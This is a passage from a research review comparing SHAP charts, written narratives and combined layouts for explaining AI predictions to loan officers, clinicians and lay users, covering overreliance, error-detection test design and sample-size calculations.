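Text and maps together did best when good explanations came with right advice and poor explanations came with wrong advice. Expected accuracy in these cases was 76.5% with text alone. The published differences imply about 77% with no explanation, 79% with maps alone and 84% with both. Readers may be able to check the text against the map, for instance when the map highlights a different part of the lung from the one the text describes. They spent 43.1 seconds per X-ray with both, compared with 42.8 with text alone.

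Participants gave text the best average rank (1.85 out of 4), ahead of the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and maps (3.11), so they did not see text as the riskier option. The combination received slightly more first-place rankings (40.0%) than text (38.9%). Participants also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Kayser and colleagues chose the 80 X-rays from 160 to include explanations of every quality. The errors arose naturally in the AI's output, so X-rays with poor explanations may have differed in other ways, such as being harder to read. The statistical model adjusts for differences in difficulty between images, but a planted error would be a cleaner test because it changes the explanation and leaves the X-ray the same. Many of the results are also only just significant, before correction for the number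 of comparisons.

A model trained on sentences from radiology reports wrote the text from the image and the predicted finding, not from an attribution. The text was in a radiologist's style and could include the location, size and severity of a finding, which a saliency map does not state. Its mistakes were about the patient, whereas a SHAP story can also be wrong about the model. Doctors overrelied on the text even though they can check a claim about a lung by looking at the X-ray. Loan officers cannot check a claim about the model this way unless they also have the attribution.

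### Errors in the narration alone

No published experiment appears to have planted errors only in the narration of a feature attribution and measured how often people notice them with and without the chart. A few experiments are similar in some respects.

In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 87% of participants missed the hidden instruction, including readers of both the text and the bar chart. The researchers later decided they had hidden it too well, and in 44.8% of cases participants had spent less than five seconds on the explanation. An out-of-place instruction is also quite different from a wrong statement about a feature.

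*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice errors planted in language models' step-by-step reasoning. People who agreed with a model's verdict and trusted it found fewer of the errors. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that agreeing made people careless. Missing steps were hard to notice, perhaps because readers filled them in. If the same applies to narratives based on feature attributions, people would rarely notice that a narrative had left out a feature.

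In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing the evidence behind a text helps. In one experiment, 90 people judged statements about website visitors' behaviour, some containing planted errors. One group saw only the statements, another could also look at program code, and a third had citations that displayed the steps and results behind each claim. For example, a citation for the claim that 31.3% of shoppers abandoned their baskets might show that 67.3% had added an item and 36% had reached the checkout.

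People with citations rated the wrong statements as less accurate than either of the other groups did. In a separate experiment with only correct statements, people rated the statements as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. A bank would want a chart placed beside a narrative to have both effects. But the chatbot had verified each statement against the data before adding the citations, so participants may have relied on its check instead of checking the statements themselves. The statements also reported ordinary percentages, which are easier to understand than SHAP values.

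A direct test could take stories about real predictions and change one phrase in each. The table shows how, using the invented applicant.

| Planted error | Altered sentence | Evidence against it in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | "The good credit history also raised the risk." | Its bar extends left |
| Swapped ranking | "The main reason is the applicant's unemployment." | The account has a longer bar |
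| Wrong value | "The applicant's part-time job added to the risk." | The label says "unemployed" |
| Invented cause | "The overdraft led the applicant to miss earlier repayments." | None |

People who see only the story have no firm evidence against any of these sentences. They can only flag what sounds unlikely, such as a good credit history raising the risk. They would be just as likely to flag that sentence if it were true, as it can be for a model with odd habits. The test therefore needs accurate stories as well, including some with surprising facts, and a score that takes false alarms into account:

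detection score = share of altered stories flagged − share of accurate stories flagged

Suppose people who read only the story flag 50% of the altered stories and 45% of the accurate ones, while people who also have the chart flag 70% and 15%. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives scores of 5 and 55 points, so adding the chart raises the score by 50 points. Counting only the errors found would show a gain of just 20 points. Researchers should also alter the stories by hand, because a language model might restore the plausible version.

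Software can already find some of these errors. In *How good is my story?*, GPT-4o extracted the order and direction of the effects from each story, and the researchers compared them with the SHAP table. This check flagged all 60 stories written from shuffled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct stories written by people. It also found mistakes or unclear wording in seven of the 60 stories people wrote.

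*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that uses a similar check to tell a language model which feature has the wrong rank, sign or value. In its main experiments, the SHAP table contained only the four most important features, so the check would miss a mistake such as the homeowner error if housing were not one of them. It would also miss an invented cause, because a SHAP table has no causes to compare it with.

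## Deciding whether to show prose, a chart or both

One layout is unlikely to suit everyone who needs a bank's loan-default predictions explained. An applicant mostly wants to know the main reason for a refusal, while a loan officer has to catch the model's mistakes. Someone who must later defend the decision to the applicant or an auditor needs reasons that other people can check. Researchers have tested some layouts much more than others.

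### What people open when they can choose

Most experiments assign each reader a format, but in their Study 2, Deng and colleagues let 24 people switch freely between a causal graph, direct text and a story. The participants had at least an undergraduate education but little or no training in causal inference. They completed six tasks about rice farming, private tutoring and supply chains, such as working out how rice yield changes as farmers apply more nitrogen. They could change a value in the graph and see how other values changed. A session took about 40 minutes, including an interview.

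All 24 participants used the graph, or the colours and values in it, to work out the basic structure. They typically changed one value, saw which others moved and followed the arrows. Some read one of the texts first and then went back to the graph to organize what they had read, but Deng and colleagues don't report how many.

Twenty people said they turned to another source when they got stuck on something specific. An arrow shows that two things are connected but not whether one raises or lowers the other, so people looked this up in the direct text, often by searching for a variable name or a word like "increase". The story was more useful for unfamiliar subjects. One participant did not see what the leaf area of rice had to do with lodging (plants falling over) until the story described how a larger leaf area makes it more likely. The same participant complained that the story included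 unnecessary information, and six others found the characters or plot distracting. Nearly everyone (22 people) mentioned some burden from length, repetition or jargon.

Fourteen people checked one source against another, or against their own experience or outside evidence. One formed a first idea from the story and then looked to the direct text to confirm it. Seventeen either had trouble with causes that had conflicting effects or wanted to hold some variables constant. Some of them asked for a line chart of one variable's effect, which a longer story would not have given them.

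A SHAP chart already shows the direction of each effect, so users of an attribution screen would have less need to look that up, but they would still need help with obscure feature names.

The counts are a rough guide because they combine what people did with what they said. For example, the 23 people counted for the story include some who only acknowledged its value, which the interviewers had asked about directly. The study also doesn't report whether people who switched more gave better answers.

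### Clinicians with a SHAP plot and a written explanation

Like loan officers, doctors know the subject and are responsible for the decision. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each case, they made a decision, saw a computer system's recommendation and could then change their decision. Each clinician saw six cases with the recommendation alone, six with a SHAP plot added, and six with both the plot and a written clinical explanation.

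The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = |final decision − first decision| / |recommendation − first decision|

If a doctor plans to order two units of blood, sees a recommendation of four and then decides on three, the weight of advice is 0.5.

| Average | Recommendation only | With SHAP plot | With SHAP plot and text |
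|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | about 0.5 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |
| Trust score | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The first three rows combine the published averages for senior doctors, fellows and residents. Trust and satisfaction rose more when the plot was added to the recommendation than when the text was added to the plot. Adding the text didn't make the system seem more complicated. Agreement that the system was "unnecessarily complex" stayed just under 2 out of 5 in all three formats.

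Some groups changed much more than others. Among senior doctors, the weight of advice rose from 0.34 to 0.57 with the plot and to 0.73 with the text. In surgical departments, it rose from 0.48 to 0.50 with the plot and to 0.58 with the text, but the change was not significant. These groups are small (the published averages imply only 11 senior doctors), so the contrast may be due to chance.

The experiment shows that adding a written explanation to a SHAP plot makes clinicians follow the advice more. The researchers present their findings as a guide to best practice, but the abstract and the supplementary tables give no results for wrong recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show that clinicians make better decisions.

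Clinicians who gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability also accepted more advice. But in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a study of prescriptions for sepsis, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI. A bank therefore can't assume that how much staff like an explanation predicts whether they will act on it.

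### Readers who can check the advice and readers who can't

The skin disease experiment did include wrong advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed figures for 623 lay people who judged whether images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the text explanations. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

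| AI output | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text improved lay people's accuracy the most overall, but also reduced it the most when the AI was wrong. Whether a designer should use it depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm the mistakes do. For 1,000 images with the same share of wrong predictions, text would produce about 40 more correct decisions than showing the prediction alone where the AI is right (833 × 0.048) and about 11 fewer where it is wrong (167 × 0.065). Text is the better choice unless each of the 11 added mistakes does nearly four times as much harm as each of the 40 prevented. A missed melanoma could easily be that much more harmful than an unnecessary appointment.

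The 153 primary care physicians in the experiment had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph, and text improved their accuracy least, according to MIT IMES. Xu attributes this to clinicians testing the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use the explanation to form an initial opinion. If this is right, a new loan officer may react to a narrative more like a lay person than like an experienced colleague.

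Whether readers need prose or a chart depends on more than whether they are experts. The data scientists who used XAIstories were less enthusiastic about stories than lay people were, but they knew how to read a force plot. Experts in other subjects may not know how to read an attribution. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found that experts understood text better than a graph, while non-experts showed no such difference. Experts also rated text as more usable than a SHAP design. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals liked SHAP charts for their quick overview, but one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A short explanation cleared up most of the confusion. Some also wanted the normal range for each measurement, which would be easy to add to a chart.

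There is less evidence about people who must justify a decision. In the *GraphXAIN* study by Cedro and Martens, machine-learning specialists rated the chart and narrative together as the most suitable for communicating predictions to others (4.2 out of 5, against 3.8 for the narrative alone and 2.8 for the chart alone). But the specialists were guessing what would work for other people. Cedro and Martens did not ask those people, or test whether they could spot a bad justification.

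### Comparing the layouts

Prose alone may be enough for an applicant who wants the gist, provided it includes the main numbers and any important factor in the applicant's favour. It's a poor choice for anyone who must catch mistakes. A chart alone shows the attributions directly but is no help to someone who doesn't know what the bars mean.

Showing prose beside the chart solves both problems in principle. Doctors reading chest X-rays seemed to benefit from seeing text and a saliency map together when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. But no one has tested whether people can use a SHAP chart to catch errors in the prose next to it.

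If the screen shows both prose and a chart, the chart should probably come first. In *Multimodal Data Comprehension*, people mentioned secondary patterns in 69 of 120 cases when they saw a news chart before the text, but in only 22 of 120 when they read the text first. As the researchers acknowledge, order alone doesn't explain this difference, because the articles and their charts contained different information. The participants also never saw the chart and text at the same time, whereas bank staff would.

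A label on a chart may guide readers less strongly than a paragraph does. Six of ten people reported that the length of baseball games was back to 1980s levels when a note on the chart said so, compared with all ten when a paragraph said so first. A bank could label the longest bar "main reason: overdrawn account" and leave readers to look at the other bars themselves.

Another option is to show the chart first and let readers open the story if they want it. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposes a similar design, in which users press a button to see a brief explanation in plain language and can then ask for more. Asked in Study 2 interviews about the ideal explanation, 21 of the 24 participants wanted one that was layered, available on request or adapted to what they were doing. This was a stated preference, and Deng and colleagues did not test a chart with an optional story against one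 where the story is always visible.

Making explanations available on request doesn't by itself prevent overreliance. The dashboard in the loan experiment by He and colleagues showed explanations one at a time, on request, and still increased overreliance. The scripted chat gave users less choice, since they had to receive at least two explanations before they could end it.

Better evidence supports a separate warning for unusual inputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes an experiment in which 800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Two apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced them because it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Half of the participants saw a red message about the odd combination, with a request to take it into account. Their estimates were significantly further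 from the model's inflated prices than those of the other participants.

Without the message, people who could see the model's formula corrected these prices less than people who saw only its output. With the message, the two groups did not differ significantly. The researchers think the details of the formula distracted people from the strange apartment. A long narrative might do the same. However, the message appeared only when something really was wrong. A bank's automatic check would also flag some harmless cases, and staff might learn to ignore it.

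The table summarizes the options. The third column is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Layout | What researchers have tested on people | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story alone | Ratings, comprehension | Giving applicants the main reason | Readers can't check it |
| Chart alone | Ratings, comprehension, reliance | Staff who have learned to read it | Newcomers may misread the numbers |
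| Story beside chart | Ratings, acceptance of advice | Justifying a decision to others | The story may decide what readers see in the chart |
| Chart first, story on request | Only whether people like the idea | Staff with many cases to review | Unknown effect on mistakes |
| Separate warning | Correcting a model's errors, without a story | Anyone who must catch mistakes | False alarms |

A sensible design for loan officers would combine several of these. It would first ask for the officer's own view, because Xu and colleagues found that when the AI's advice was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw it before deciding. It would then show the prediction, any warning, and a chart with plain feature names, with text available on request. Each part has some support, but nobody has tested the combination.

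To justify a decision, text that states the contributions directly is safer than a story, because an auditor can check each statement against the chart. The bank should keep the text, the chart and the input data together.

### How many people a test needs

A bank should test its own screen before release. Suppose staff catch 60% of planted errors with the current chart, and the bank wants to know whether adding a story lowers this to 50%. The number of judgements it needs for each screen is:

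n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%. The value z₂ = 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the fall is real.

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

The number depends heavily on the size of the fall. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530 judgements per screen.

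The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, as they would be if 385 different people each judged one story. Ten judgements by one person contain less information than ten by different people, because some people catch most errors and others catch few. The usual correction multiplies n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ measures how similar one person's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (all the same). If ρ is 0.1, the bank needs these numbers for each screen:

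| Judgements per person | Total judgements | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 539 | 108 |
| 10 | 732 | 74 |
| 20 | 1,117 | 56 |
| 40 | 1,887 | 48 |

Asking each person for more judgements greatly reduces the number of people needed at first, but further increases make little difference. Even with hundreds of judgements each, the bank would need at least 39 people per screen. If ρ were 0.3, the bank would need 143 people per screen instead of 74 at ten judgements each.

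These figures count only the altered stories. Adding an equal number of accurate stories to measure false alarms would double the number of cases each person judges. The altered stories should contain many different errors. If everyone judges the same ten stories, the result may not apply to other stories.

A non-significant result would not prove that the story is harmless. The bank should decide in advance on the largest fall in detection rate it would accept, say 10 percentage points, and release the new screen only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall that large. If both screens really have a detection rate of 60%, about 377 independent judgements per screen give the new screen an 80% chance of passing this test.

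### What a pilot with 20 people can establish

A pilot with 20 people can detect only a strong preference. At least 15 of them must choose the same format for the result to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, and with exactly 15, the 95% interval for the true share still runs from 51% to 91%. If 75% of all users prefer prose, the pilot has only a 62% chance of producing a significant result.

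Ratings from small groups of experts have the same problem. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with text written by a language model increased their trust in a model's predictions. A rough 95% interval for that share is 65% to 99%. The cardiologists rated only the combined reports, so we can't tell from their answers what the text added.

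A pilot with 20 people per screen and one judgement each would provide almost no evidence about whether error detection fell by 10 points, because the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 31 points either way.

It is much better at finding problems with the screen itself, such as a confusing axis label or a sentence that people misread. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 20 people will run into it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. To find such problems, the bank should watch people use the screen and ask them to explain a prediction in their own words, because a preference question would probably miss them.
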